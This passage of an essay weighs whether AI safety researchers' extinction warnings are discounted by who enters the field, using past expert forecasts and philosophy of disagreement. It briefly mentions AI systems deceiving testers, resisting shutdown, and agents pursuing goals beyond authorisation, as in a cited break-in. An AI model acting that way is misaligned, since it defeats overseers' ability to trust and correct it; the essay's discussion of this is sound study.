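Paul Ehrlich's warning about famine is the clearest failure of the seven. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), he wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. The forecasting researchers Green and Armstrong quote this passage against him in *Forecasting global climate change* (2014).

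Ehrlich was a Stanford biologist who specialised in butterflies. He had read popular books about overpopulation as a student and took up the subject in public because it alarmed him, though he hadn't chosen to study butterflies out of fear of famine. His forecast depended mainly on farming and economics, in which he had no special training.

Several million people died in famines in the 1970s, many of them in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Cambodia, but this was a small fraction of what Paul Ehrlich predicted in *The Population Bomb*, and the world's death rate fell. His defenders credit new high-yielding varieties of wheat and rice with averting the disaster. But farmers in India and Pakistan were already planting the new wheat when the book came out. The new crops don't excuse his forecast, because he had written that nothing could now prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate.

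In 2009 Ehrlich and his wife Anne, who had helped write *The Population Bomb*, disagreed with its critics. They argued that the book's most serious flaw was probably that it was too optimistic about the future.

Ehrlich's other famous defeat shows why a single result is weak evidence. In 1980 he and two colleagues bet the economist Julian Simon that the inflation-adjusted prices of five metals would rise over the next ten years, and they lost. Economists later found that Ehrlich's side would have won the same bet in most ten-year periods since 1900.

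### Weapons of mass destruction

In 2005 the office of Richard Lugar, a US senator who had worked for years on securing Soviet weapons, surveyed specialists in weapons proliferation and national security. The 85 who replied estimated the chances of attacks anywhere in the world within ten years. Their average estimates were about 30% for a nuclear explosion, about 40% for a radiological attack (which spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion), and a little over 30% each for biological and chemical attacks. Lugar's office had chosen whom to invite. Many respondents had probably entered the field because they thought such attacks were a serious danger, though the survey included no question about this.

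By mid-2015 there had been no nuclear or radiological attack and no large biological one. Chemical attacks had occurred, including chlorine bombings in Iraq in 2007 and a sarin attack near Damascus in 2013 that killed hundreds of people at least.

The lack of a nuclear attack is only weak evidence against the 30% estimate, which is what people usually remember from this survey and which looks absurdly high in hindsight. The specialists gave a 70% probability to what happened. A calmer forecaster who had put the chance of an attack at 1% would have given the same outcome 99%, so the likelihood ratio in that forecaster's favour is only 99/70, or about 1.4. The four estimates also add up to about 1.3, so the specialists expected one or two of the four kinds of attack, and one kind occurred.

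Even this modest defence is generous to the experts, because the worst chemical attack came in a civil war, whereas much of the concern in 2005 was about terrorists. Police work and better-guarded stockpiles may also have prevented an attack. The nuclear warning remains unresolved because nobody can know what would have happened if governments had left the stockpiles alone. Nuclear and biological experts' forecasts from the 2022 tournament will take even longer to score, since many run to 2100.

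### Pandemics before COVID-19

Pandemic specialists were right that something like COVID-19 would come, but they had been wrong before. Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* describes the best-known mistake. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new flu strain, and one died. The strain resembled the one that had killed 40–50 million people in 1918 and 1919.

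The specialists had reasons to worry. Every new strain had caused a major epidemic, typically after appearing at a low level late in the previous flu season. According to one theory, major epidemics came every eleven years, so the next was due in 1977. According to another, deadly strains returned after sixty or seventy years.

A member of the vaccine advisory committee suggested stockpiling the vaccine until there were clearer signs of a pandemic, but the idea was never really discussed at the committee's meeting. When President Gerald Ford consulted the country's leading experts, they voted unanimously to vaccinate everyone. Many of them later said that Ford seemed to have made up his mind already. Meanwhile, British researchers had given the virus to six volunteers, only four of whom developed even minor symptoms.

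About 40 million of 200 million Americans received the vaccine before officials suspended the programme because of a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December 1976 they had reports of 107 cases, including six deaths. The warning was false. The flu didn't reappear anywhere in the world that winter, and vaccination can't explain its absence because 160 million Americans and nearly everyone abroad hadn't received the vaccine.

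Later warnings had a mixed record. In 2005 a United Nations official said a bird flu pandemic could kill between 5 million and 150 million people, but that virus has never spread easily from person to person. A different swine flu did cause a pandemic in 2009, but it was milder than many specialists had feared.

In 2007 virologists in Hong Kong warned that bat coronaviruses, combined with the trade in exotic animals for food, were a time bomb. In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which the World Health Organization and the World Bank had set up, warned of a fast-moving respiratory disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people. COVID-19 began within months, and the World Health Organization estimates that it caused about 15 million deaths, directly or indirectly, in 2020 and 2021.

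COVID-19 bore out the specialists' general warning. But hardly any of them had given a date, and flu pandemics in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009 already made another pandemic of some kind very likely. Specialists did worse at the harder task of judging which countries were best prepared. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first and Britain second, and both went on to suffer very high death tolls.

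It is hard to say how much selection affected these warnings. Many people go into infectious disease because they want to fight it, but someone who wants to treat malaria may have no view about pandemics. Nobody seems to have asked these specialists what they believed when they started.

### The Year 2000 problem

Programmers had long saved memory by storing only the last two digits of the year, so many computers would have read 2000 as 1900. Robert Bemer, an American programmer, pointed this out in the 1970s. Peter de Jager, a Canadian consultant, brought it to wide attention in 1993 with his article "Doomsday 2000". Neither had gone into computing because of the date problem, though de Jager later earned money by speaking about it.

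Predictions about the Y2K computer bug ranged from wrong bills to failed power grids. The economist Edward Yardeni put the chance of a global recession at 70%. By common estimates, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong on January 1, 2000. One of the more serious failures was at a laboratory in Sheffield, England, where a computer miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women.

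Italy and Russia spent far less on Y2K repairs than the United States or Britain, and they had little trouble. So did many small businesses in rich countries that had done nothing to prepare. Defenders of the repairs reply that these countries and businesses relied less on old custom-built software and benefited from fixes that manufacturers had already made for everyone. This is reasonable, and the faults that programmers repaired were real. The repairs probably prevented many costly local failures, but the unprepared had so little trouble that the predictions of general collapse must have been wrong.

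### Climate projections

Climate science offers a better test than any single warning, because researchers have published dated projections for decades. In 2013 Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes, Jessica O'Reilly and Michael Oppenheimer reviewed earlier checks of those projections and concluded that climate scientists tend to understate what is coming, which they called "erring on the side of least drama". For example, sea level had been rising faster than the middle of the range projected by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The IPCC's main sea-level figures in 2007 also left out the possibility that ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica would speed up, because nobody could model it well.

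Brysse and her colleagues blamed the habits of scientists, who value restraint and scepticism and worry more about overstating a danger than understating it. If they are right, years of work in a field can make experts understate a danger, which would be the opposite of the immersion effect that critics suspect among AI safety researchers. However, their evidence is a set of examples, and there are counterexamples. The IPCC's 2007 report wrongly said that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035, a claim the IPCC withdrew in 2010. Two of Brysse's colleagues, Oreskes and Oppenheimer, were also well known for urging action on climate change.

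Later checks have been more favourable to climate projections. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with later observations. Ten matched, and fourteen did once the researchers adjusted for differences between assumed and actual emissions. The IPCC's 1990 projection of about 0.3°C of warming per decade was too high, partly because the Montreal Protocol cut CFCs, which trap heat. In 2025 Torbjörn Törnqvist and colleagues found that the IPCC's mid-1990s projection for sea level was within about a centimetre of the actual rise over thirty years, though it underestimated the contribution from melting ice sheets.

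Climate scientists' temperature projections have been about right overall, and some of their ice projections have underestimated the loss. If many people had entered the field because they were worried, and had exaggerated the projections as a result, the projections should have been too high. Early modellers such as Syukuro Manabe said they were curious, not worried, though younger climate scientists may well have joined out of concern. But these projections come from physical models that other people can inspect, and they predict temperatures and sea levels rather than the end of civilisation. Their accuracy is much weaker evidence about experts who have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe by judgement.

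### Two attempts to count

Counting cases seems fairer than relying on case studies, which anyone can pick to suit a conclusion. Hansen and Tickner began by searching the literature and interviewing experts from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks for alleged false alarms about health and the environment. They found 88 cases that somebody had called an overreaction, most of them from a handful of books and websites critical of such scares.

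A case counted as a false positive only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and scientists later had at least "high confidence" that it didn't exist, which meant a confidence of 67% or more. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner had developed this definition with a third author, as Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, explain. Counting the verdicts in their list of cases gives these totals:

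| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 |
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would have created another | 6 |
| False positive | 4 |

The four false alarms were 1976 swine flu, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of American maize. Hansen and Tickner concluded that fear of false alarms is no reason to avoid precautions.

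Their definition suits a study of regulators, but it's a poor way to score experts. They put the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism among the alarms that led to no regulation, so it doesn't count as a false positive, even though large studies found no such link. Counting only the 28 real risks and the four false positives, the alarms were right 88% of the time. If we also treat all 11 unregulated alarms as false, the figure drops to 65%, and if the 32 uncertain cases are false too, it drops to 37%. None of these figures measures how often alarms in general are right, because the list leaves out all undisputed alarms.

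In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) made the more basic objection that Hansen and his colleagues had labelled many highly uncertain risks as real without evidence of harm. For example, he argued, they had treated the assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that fears about dioxin were justified. Cox wrote that under such criteria even risks that don't exist can pass as real, which might explain why Hansen's team found so few false alarms.

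Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong asked experts and searched the literature for past alarms that resembled the one about global warming. *The Global Warming Alarm* (Green 2011) reports that they received 71 suggestions and kept 26. They kept only alarms that involved a forecast of human catastrophe caused by human effects on the physical environment, had support from experts, politicians and the media, and included calls for strong action.

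Armstrong, Green and Soon (2011) told a committee of the US Congress that none of the 26 forecasts had been correct. Their testimony, *Research to date on Forecasting for the Manmade Global Warming Alarm*, also reported that governments had intervened in 23 cases, never effectively, and had done harm in 20.

Both teams had commitments that fit their results. Hansen and Tickner's review appeared in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), part of a project meant to show the harm done by neglecting the precautionary principle, the idea that uncertainty about a danger is no excuse for inaction. The project's first volume covered only warnings that people had wrongly ignored. Armstrong and colleagues had already concluded that the global warming alarm was an "anti-scientific political movement" before they studied past alarms to predict how it would end.

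The Institute of Public Affairs, an Australian free-market think tank, published the 2014 version of Green and Armstrong's work, in which they said there was no need to worry about climate change. They forecast that global temperatures would stay within half a degree of the 2013 average for the rest of the century. By NASA's measurements, 2024 was about 0.6°C warmer than 2013.

The results were opposite largely because the cases were chosen differently. Hansen and Tickner collected accusations of overreaction, and their sources had little reason to leave out doubtful ones, so it isn't surprising that many proved unfounded. Green and Armstrong asked for "alarms", a word people tend to use for warnings that came to nothing. When a danger proves real, people usually remember it as a disaster or a discovery. Green and Armstrong's list of 26 alarms doesn't include the mercury poisoning at Minamata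 in Japan, where a factory's waste killed and crippled people who ate local fish.

But the teams also disagreed about the same cases:

| Alarm | Green and Armstrong | Hansen and Tickner |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs and the ozone layer | Wrong | Real risk |
| Acid rain | Wrong | Real risk |
| Second-hand smoke and lung cancer | Wrong | Real risk |
| Radon in homes | Wrong | Real risk |
| Mercury in fish | Wrong | Real risk |
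| Mad cow disease | Wrong | Uncertain |
| Electromagnetic fields and cancer | Wrong | Uncertain |
| Fluoride in drinking water | Wrong | Led to no regulation |

Some of Green and Armstrong's verdicts are wrong. They dismiss the ozone warning partly because the sea releases far more chlorine than CFCs do, but rain washes sea salt out of the air before it can reach the ozone layer. They also say there is no scientific evidence that lead from car exhausts did harm in practice. But lead is known to damage children's brains, and the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than three quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990, largely because leaded petrol was disappearing.

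In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, Gelman (2013) checked the two cases he knew something about. Green and Armstrong had scored the radon forecast −1, for "wrong direction", which would mean that breathing radon at home saves lives. They also gave −1 to the fear that electrical wiring causes cancer, where Gelman thought the right score was 0, for no effect. A commenter on his post noticed that none of the 26 alarms had received +1, the score for an accurate forecast.

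The two teams cite the same American research programme on acid rain but stress different findings. Green and Armstrong emphasise that it found little environmental damage and no harm to people, while Hansen and Tickner point to the damage it found in some sensitive forests, especially spruce and fir at high altitude. Both descriptions fit a danger that was real but smaller than many people feared, and neither team had a category for that. Mad cow disease was probably another such case. Green and Armstrong mention a forecast of 10 million deaths by 2010, while the human form of the disease has killed fewer than 200 people in Britain. However, most scientists accept that infected beef caused those deaths, and the slaughter of millions of cattle may have prevented others.

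### Did self-selected experts do worse?

The seven cases can be set side by side, though several of the entries are debatable:

| Case | Had fear of the danger drawn them to the subject? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone depletion | No | Partly borne out, the rest averted |
| Recombinant DNA | No | Mostly false |
| Year 2000 problem | No | Faults real and mostly repaired, collapse false |
| Climate change | Mostly not, among the pioneers | Temperature projections about right |
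| Famine | Yes, though not to biology | False |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Probably, for many | Chemical attacks only, the rest unresolved |
| Pandemics | Perhaps, for some | False in 1976, borne out in 2020 |

Suppose we classify each case as right or wrong, and count the Year 2000 problem and pandemics as right. Experts were then right in three of the four cases where fear hadn't drawn them to the subject, and in one of the three where it had. If being right were unrelated to why experts took up the subject, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in the same direction 37% of the time. Judging one or two doubtful cases differently could also remove or reverse the gap.

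The two groups also differ in other ways. Ehrlich was writing outside his specialty, while Molina and Rowland were working within theirs. All seven cases are famous, so the list leaves out forgotten warnings, whether the specialists who gave them were worried or merely curious.

The experts' accuracy seems to have depended at least as much on what they were predicting as on why they had taken up the subject. They did fairly well on physical processes such as ozone chemistry and warming. They did worse on how well people would cope, which they usually underestimated, as with famine, the Year 2000 problem and the politics of CFCs, though the 2019 preparedness rankings overestimated it. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report on AI disagreed with him mostly about how people would cope.

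A proper test would collect experts' warnings before anyone knows the outcome and record why each expert took up the subject. Even if experts drawn to the subject by fear were right 40% of the time and the others 60%, researchers would need about 97 scored warnings from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

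## Does selection or immersion discredit expert warnings?

Selection and immersion are good reasons to give an expert's warning less weight, but not to ignore it. Ignoring AI safety researchers altogether would make sense only if the causes of their belief had nothing to do with whether AI is dangerous, which is unlikely to be true of most of them. The argument for ignoring them goes like this:

1. AI safety researchers believe in the danger mainly because of who entered the field and how long they have spent in it.
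2. Those causes would have produced the belief even if there were no danger.
3. A belief produced in that way is no evidence of danger.

The three premises together imply that we should set the researchers' testimony aside, but each is weaker than it looks.

### What an entry rule explains

Nobody has measured how much of the researchers' belief comes from selection and immersion. In the hypothetical population used earlier, selection could explain much or little of the gap between safety researchers and superforecasters, depending on how worried people had to be before they joined the field.

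Even a very strong selection effect can explain only why a field is full of worried people, not why any one of them was worried in the first place. In 1984 Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, illustrated this distinction by imagining a room that admits only children who can read at a certain level. The rule explains why every child in the room can read, but Sam, one of those children, can read because of his lessons and perhaps his parents. Similarly, a worried expert may have an anxious temperament, or she may have come across a good argument.

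Selection mostly makes it a mistake to count how many people in the field agree, because many of those who disagree work elsewhere. It also means that a particular researcher's estimate is more likely to be too high than too low, since people who overestimated the danger by chance were more likely to join, but this doesn't show that she reasons badly. Immersion is a more personal problem because it changes what the researcher herself believes.

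### Would they have been worried anyway?

Some safety researchers would probably worry about AI even if it were harmless, because they expect disaster in general, as some participants in the 2022 tournament seemed to.

Others joined because an argument persuaded them, so the cause of their belief is also their reason for it. Roger White (2010) gives an example in *You just believe that because*. He believes his friend Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen, usually a boy's name. The memory causes the belief and also helps justify it. If a researcher joined the field after reading that AI systems may resist being switched off, it's no objection to her view that she believed in the danger before she was paid to work on it.

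How much this helps depends on what persuaded her. People wrote the best-known theoretical arguments for AI risk long before today's systems existed, and would have written them even if those systems were going to turn out harmless. The existence of a persuasive argument is therefore weak evidence of danger. It matters more whether the people who accept such arguments are better at recognising sound ones than the people who reject them. Able people who take their time are surely more likely to accept a sound argument than an unsound one, but the difference may be small when the argument is long and concerns something nobody has seen.

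Experiments are better in this respect because their results could have been different. Suppose a researcher joined the field after watching an AI system deceive its testers, and would not have joined if it hadn't. Her presence then depends on a fact about AI, and the more researchers are like her, the stronger their worry is as evidence. The best-known examples are Hinton and Bengio, who became openly alarmed only after seeing the systems of 2022 and 2023.

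### The genetic fallacy

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. The German chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake seizing its own tail. He was right that benzene is a ring, even though a dream is a very poor reason to believe anything about a molecule.

The fallacy is easy to invoke too often, though. If Kekulé had asked other chemists to take his word for the structure of benzene, the dream would have been a good reason to refuse. It didn't matter because he also had evidence about how benzene reacts, which they could check. People can also check a safety researcher's argument if she sets it out, and a critic who replies by talking about her friends or her salary hasn't answered it. But if she says that there is a 30% chance of catastrophe and asks people to trust her judgement, they need to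 know how she arrived at the number.

The argument for ignoring safety researchers also relies on two different meanings of "would have believed it anyway". It could mean that the researchers would be equally likely to worry whether or not AI is dangerous, in which case their testimony would be worthless. Or it could mean that they might worry even if AI were safe, but are more likely to worry if it is dangerous. Their testimony would then be weaker evidence but still useful, like a smoke alarm that burnt toast can also set off. The evidence on selection and immersion supports, at most, the second claim.

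Joshua White similarly argues in *The epistemology of enculturation* that a belief can be justified even if it reflects the believer's culture and the believer knows that it does.

An influence on someone's beliefs that looks irrelevant can sometimes help them judge correctly. *Not so irrelevant* discusses this possibility through standpoint epistemology, in which philosophers argue that a person's place in society can make certain truths easier to see. For example, a woman whose gender has influenced her views on abortion might have reason to welcome that influence. Someone who works on a danger because it frightens her may likewise notice warning signs that a calmer person would miss, though she may also mistake harmless things for warning signs.

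### Oxford or Harvard?

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose to study at Oxford instead of Harvard because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths. Analytic truths, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", are true because of what the words mean, and synthetic ones are true because of how the world is. Philosophers who had studied at Harvard tended to reject the distinction, although they knew the same arguments. Cohen accepted it, and he was disturbed to think that he did so because he had gone to Oxford.

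A safety researcher could have the same worry. Suppose she discovered LessWrong at nineteen, joined the field at twenty-two and now puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 30%. An equally able friend went to a university laboratory where nobody talked about the subject. He has since read the same arguments and puts the chance at 1%. She suspects she would say 1% too if she had gone to his laboratory.

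The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that people in this position needn't worry. If her reasons are good, she can simply count herself lucky to have come across them. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, replies that this would let people ignore even the most damning evidence that they have made a mistake. Someone who learns that a hypnotist made her believe that Portland is the capital of Maine ought to doubt it, and can't just congratulate herself on having met a well-informed hypnotist. (The capital is Augusta.)

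Roger White thinks that a belief's origin does not undermine it on its own. When it seems to, something else is responsible, such as the discovery that intelligent people disagree. Vavova describes how he defends this with a version of Cohen's story in which Harvard has no graduate students, but Cohen knows that if it had any, they would reject the distinction. White accepts that this should make Cohen less confident in his belief, but argues that the best explanations of why still depend on disagreement, even though the people who would disagree don't exist.

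If White is right, the researcher should worry about her friend's disagreement, not about how she found LessWrong. His 1% estimate should trouble her if he has studied the arguments as carefully as she has, but much less if he has only skimmed them. Vavova objects that a shared bias would be a problem even if nobody disagreed. If a dictator had brainwashed the whole population, for example, the fact that everyone agreed would not be reassuring. This seems right, and it matters for a field whose members mostly talk to each other.

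On Schoenfield's view in *Permission to Believe* (2014), the answer depends on whether the evidence allows more than one reasonable conclusion, and she thinks it often does. Palaeontologists who have read the same papers disagree about what killed the dinosaurs, and it would be odd to call most of them irrational. No general principle of reasoning seems to fix exactly how many black ravens a person must see before rationally believing that all ravens are black. People can weigh the same evidence by different standards, and more than one set may be reasonable.

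To work out when a belief's origin should matter, Schoenfield starts with an easy case. You solve a logic problem, then learn that your teacher flipped a coin to decide whether to drug your coffee, and that people who take this drug nearly always get such problems wrong. You should become less confident in your answer. This could be because you may have reasoned irrationally, or because your answer may be false.

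Schoenfield argues that you should lower your confidence in a conclusion if, leaving aside your reasoning about it, you have grounds to think there was a significant chance of reaching it irrationally. A rule based on the risk of falsehood, rather than irrationality, would require too much. When the evidence allows two opposite conclusions, you would have to admit, leaving aside your own reasoning, that you could easily have reached the false one. You would then have to give up your belief in every such case, and people could never reasonably disagree.

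Schoenfield applies her rule to someone who grew up in a religious community and would have been an atheist if he had grown up elsewhere. She assumes that the evidence about God allows either belief, and that either upbringing would have given him reasonable standards. Since his belief would have been rational either way, he can keep the one he has.

The researcher can keep her 30% estimate on the same grounds, if 1% and 30% are both reasonable responses to the evidence. She learned from her community to take theoretical arguments seriously, while her friend learned in his laboratory to distrust untestable claims. But she should become less confident if she finds she has broken her own standards, perhaps by repeating an argument she never checked.

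This doesn't help a listener much. Schoenfield asks whether the researcher may keep her belief, but a listener wants to know whether to adopt it. If 1% and 30% are both reasonable, the researcher's reasonableness gives him no grounds to prefer 30%. He needs to know how likely people in her position are to be right, which Schoenfield's rule doesn't address.

Vavova's own rule is more useful to him. She holds that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief itself or on the arguments for it. In her main example, you read data in an experiment on whether pets help chronically ill patients, and leave convinced that they do. The experimenters later tell you that half the participants had watched a video with subliminal cues that pushed them towards a particular reading of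 the data, but they can't tell you which half you were in.

You have learned that there is about a 50% chance that something distorted your judgement, so you should become less confident. It would be silly to conclude that you were in the unaffected half because pets clearly do help. The experimenter has no such reason to doubt herself. Somebody could have tampered with her judgement too, just as she could be a brain in a vat, but she has no evidence that this is likely. Vavova therefore rejects the stricter rule that people must doubt a belief whenever they can't show independently that they are reliable. Nobody could meet that standard for all their beliefs at once, so following it would mean doubting everything.

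Vavova thinks that the real Cohen probably should have become less confident. He thought that Oxford and Harvard were equally good places to learn philosophy. But their students left with opposite beliefs, so at least one school was leading students to a false belief, and he had no independent reason to think it was Harvard. He would have had such a reason if he had known, for instance, that W. V. Quine, who attacked the distinction at Harvard, won students over by charisma, while A. J. Ayer at Oxford was dull.

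To apply this rule, the researcher has to put aside her views about AI risk and the arguments for them. She still knows that many of her colleagues came from communities that already feared AI, and that the field's largest funder mostly backs people who want to reduce the danger. She also knows that her friend's colleagues build AI systems for a living and would prefer to believe those systems are safe. If the two of them seem equally well placed to learn the truth, both should become less confident. She can keep more of her confidence if she finds, for example, that people in her field readily change their minds when an experiment contradicts them.

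Vavova doesn't say how much anyone should adjust their estimate, and she points out that nobody can correct for an influence without knowing whether it raised or lowered that estimate. A researcher should lower her estimate if she has absorbed her colleagues' alarm, but raise it if she has kept it down for fear of sounding mad.

### Do a hundred experts count a hundred times?

Some people try to avoid these puzzles by counting how many experts are on each side. In Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, the listener is a novice who has to choose between two experts and has no opinion of his own to judge them by. A juror faces much the same problem when two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror didn't see the crime, but he can find out whether each witness was really there and how good their eyesight is. Goldman suggests five kinds of evidence that could do the same job with experts:

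| Evidence | What a novice finds on AI risk |
|---|---|
| Arguments and replies to critics | Plenty, though a fluent speaker may just have had more practice |
| Agreement from other experts | Much concern among safety researchers, much less among superforecasters |
| Credentials and the opinions of people who assess experts | The three winners of the 2018 Turing Award disagree |
| Interests and biases | Some on every side |
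| Past record | Experts and superforecasters about equally accurate on nearer events, with nothing to go on for extinction |

Goldman thought that a good record was probably the best evidence a novice could have. He was wary of counting heads, because people who agree may simply have copied one another. Suppose an expert called Ann warns of a danger and her colleague Ben agrees. The likelihood ratio for his agreement is

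P(Ben agrees, if Ann is right) / P(Ben agrees, if Ann is wrong).

If Ben believes whatever Ann believes, both probabilities are 1, so their ratio is 1 and his agreement adds no evidence. Goldman's example is a guru with slavish followers. If the followers would accept anything the guru said, the agreement of a thousand of them is no more evidence than the guru's opinion alone.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady agrees that counting heads is often a bad idea but denies that dependent opinions never add weight. They can add weight if followers choose their guru well. Suppose one of two gurus is reliable, and we don't know which. Ten newcomers each pick one without consulting the others, and each has a 60% chance of picking the reliable one. If seven choose Ann and three choose her rival, the odds that Ann is the reliable one are (0.6/0.4)⁴, or about 5 to 1, even if all ten merely repeat their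 guru's views from then on. But if newcomers choose whichever guru shares the fears they arrived with, the size of a guru's following is not evidence of her reliability.

In 2013 the philosopher Jennifer Lackey gave another argument that the number of experts who agree matters. People who learn something from an expert usually monitor whether she is trustworthy and whether other evidence contradicts her, so their agreement is some evidence that she is right. Suppose Ben always agrees with Ann when she is right and has a 20% chance of noticing when she is wrong. His agreement then multiplies the odds that she is right by 1/0.8, or 1.25. If ten colleagues each checked her work this way, with independent chances of noticing a mistake, their agreement would multiply the odds by 1.25¹⁰, or about 9. But if Ann taught all ten how to check, they will tend to miss the same mistakes, and their agreement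 may add little more than one colleague's would.

AI safety researchers think for themselves. Their estimates in the 2021 survey varied widely between employers, and they constantly argue about whose approach is hopeless. But many of them have read the same essays, attended the same few training programmes and taken money from the same funder. Agreement among a hundred of them is therefore stronger evidence than one researcher's opinion, but much weaker than agreement among a hundred people who reached the same view separately. Someone with different training and colleagues who comes to share their concern adds more evidence than another recruit from the same programme.

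### When only insiders can tell who is an expert

Goldman's kinds of evidence work best when a novice can see results. Someone who knows no engineering can still see that a bridge has fallen down. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term "cognitive islands" for subjects without such a test, where people have to use their own judgement of the subject to decide who is good at it. His main examples are morality and art. Someone with poor moral judgement tends to choose poor moral advisers, whose advice makes his judgement worse, so he chooses even worse advisers next time. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber, and it can trap people who are sincere and careful.

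The probability of extinction from AI looks like a cognitive island, because hardly anyone can decide who is good at estimating it without some view of how powerful AI would behave. The forum user mentioned earlier, who listened only to people who had shown they could reason seriously about weird futures, found hardly anyone who put the risk below 10%. A sceptic who listens only to people who distrust speculative arguments will find hardly anyone who puts it above 1%. Both ways of choosing experts sound sensible, but each leads the person using it back to the answer they started with.

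A track record is also little help to someone who knows nothing about the subject, because they have to decide which past predictions resemble the present one. Hansen and Tickner disagreed with Green and Armstrong even about whether the experts had been right.

Still, outsiders can inspect much of what safety researchers do. Goldman separates a field's primary questions, which its members ultimately want to answer, from secondary questions about what the evidence and arguments are and what leading researchers make of them. Safety researchers are clearly experts in the weak sense of knowing a lot about the secondary questions. They know the arguments and which experiments people have run, whereas most of the machine-learning specialists in Field's survey hardly knew basic AI safety terms. The dispute is over whether safety researchers are also better than others at answering the primary question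 of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. A listener can rely on them for an account of the evidence and remain quite unsure about their probability estimates.

### Oncologists, astrologers and philosophers of religion

If selection and immersion were enough to discredit AI safety researchers, they would discredit other groups too. Nobody becomes an oncologist without believing that cancer is dangerous, and oncologists spend decades among colleagues who agree. Most astrologers presumably believed in astrology before they took it up, and philosophers of religion believe in God far more often than other philosophers do. Anyone who ignores every such group would have to ignore oncologists, which would be unwise for someone with symptoms of cancer.

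Selection can explain very little of oncologists' belief that cancer kills, because the public believes it too. Oncologists' beliefs have also had many chances to be proved wrong, since pathologists examine the tumours and statisticians with no loyalty to oncology count the deaths.

Oncologists have been wrong about treatments. In the 1980s and 1990s, many thought that very high doses of chemotherapy, followed by a transplant of the patient's own bone marrow or blood stem cells, would save women with advanced breast cancer. Tens of thousands of women had the treatment. From 1999 onwards, randomised trials mostly found that these women lived no longer than those who had ordinary chemotherapy, and the most favourable trial turned out to be fraudulent. Doctors largely abandoned the treatment. Selection and immersion may well have fed their enthusiasm, but they were able to use trials to correct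 the mistake.

In 1985 the physicist Shawn Carlson published an experiment in which astrologers looked at a person's birth chart and tried to pick that person's personality profile out of three. Astrologers had advised on the design and expected a success rate of at least half. They were right about a third of the time, no better than guessing. That result discredits them, not selection, because it would be just as bad if they had all started out as sceptics.

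Nobody has a test like Carlson's for the existence of God. Outsiders can only read the arguments, and most philosophers in other fields are unpersuaded, though many of them have probably not read much of the literature. Selection matters more in the philosophy of religion than in oncology because there is so little other evidence.

| Claim | Can outsiders check it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer is dangerous | Yes | Confirmed |
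| Birth charts reveal personality | Yes | Failed |
| God exists | Only by judging arguments | Most other philosophers unpersuaded |
| AI agents may pursue a goal in ways their developers never authorised | Yes | Confirmed, for example by the OpenAI break-in of July 2026 |
| Advanced AI may well cause human extinction | So far, mostly by judging arguments | Disputed |

Why safety researchers entered the field hardly matters when they describe how existing systems misbehave, because they are then in much the same position as oncologists. It matters a good deal when they estimate the probability of extinction, which puts them closer to philosophers of religion. Being right about existing systems should make their extinction estimates only somewhat more credible, since skill at describing current problems may not carry over to forecasting.

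AI risk differs from the philosophy of religion because new evidence keeps arriving. As new systems behave well or badly, observers will be able to see whether the researchers' estimates respond. If the estimates rise after every alarming result and never fall after a reassuring one, there will be much stronger reason to suspect that immersion is shaping them.

### The people who stayed out

The case for ignoring safety researchers applies equally to people who dismissed AI risk and went to work on something else. Selection helps explain why these outsiders are unworried, since some of those who found the arguments convincing joined the field and no longer count as outsiders. Many outsiders have also spent years among colleagues who think the idea is absurd. Some would have dismissed the danger even if it were real, so their lack of concern is not evidence that AI is safe. For example, someone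 who read one article about AI risk in 2012, thought it sounded like science fiction and never looked at the subject again would have done the same if AI were going to kill everyone.

In Vavova's experiment, people who watched the harmless video should also lose some confidence when they hear about the subliminal cues, because they can't tell which video they saw. Similarly, people who are calm about AI and work among other calm people can't tell whether their surroundings have biased them just from how reasonable their calm seems.

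Selection distorts the average opinion of outsiders much less than that of safety researchers, but most outsiders have never thought hard about AI risk. A representative sample of the public would be of limited use on quantum physics for the same reason. The superforecasters who spent weeks studying AI risk are also a selected group, but their opinions are better evidence than those of people who dismissed it after a few minutes' thought.

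Suppose someone accepts the argument anyway and applies it to everyone whose opinion selection or immersion could explain. He has to set aside the safety researchers, the AI developers, the professional sceptics and the people who never looked further into the subject. He then has no testimony in either direction, so he can't assume that the probability of catastrophe is low and has to estimate it himself from the arguments and experiments. If he ignores the safety researchers but concludes that AI is probably safe because most sensible people aren't worried, he is relying on testimony that his own argument rules out.

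## How much should a listener discount a warning from a self-selected expert?

The discount depends on how likely the listener would be to hear the same warning if there were no danger. The calculation is easiest in odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

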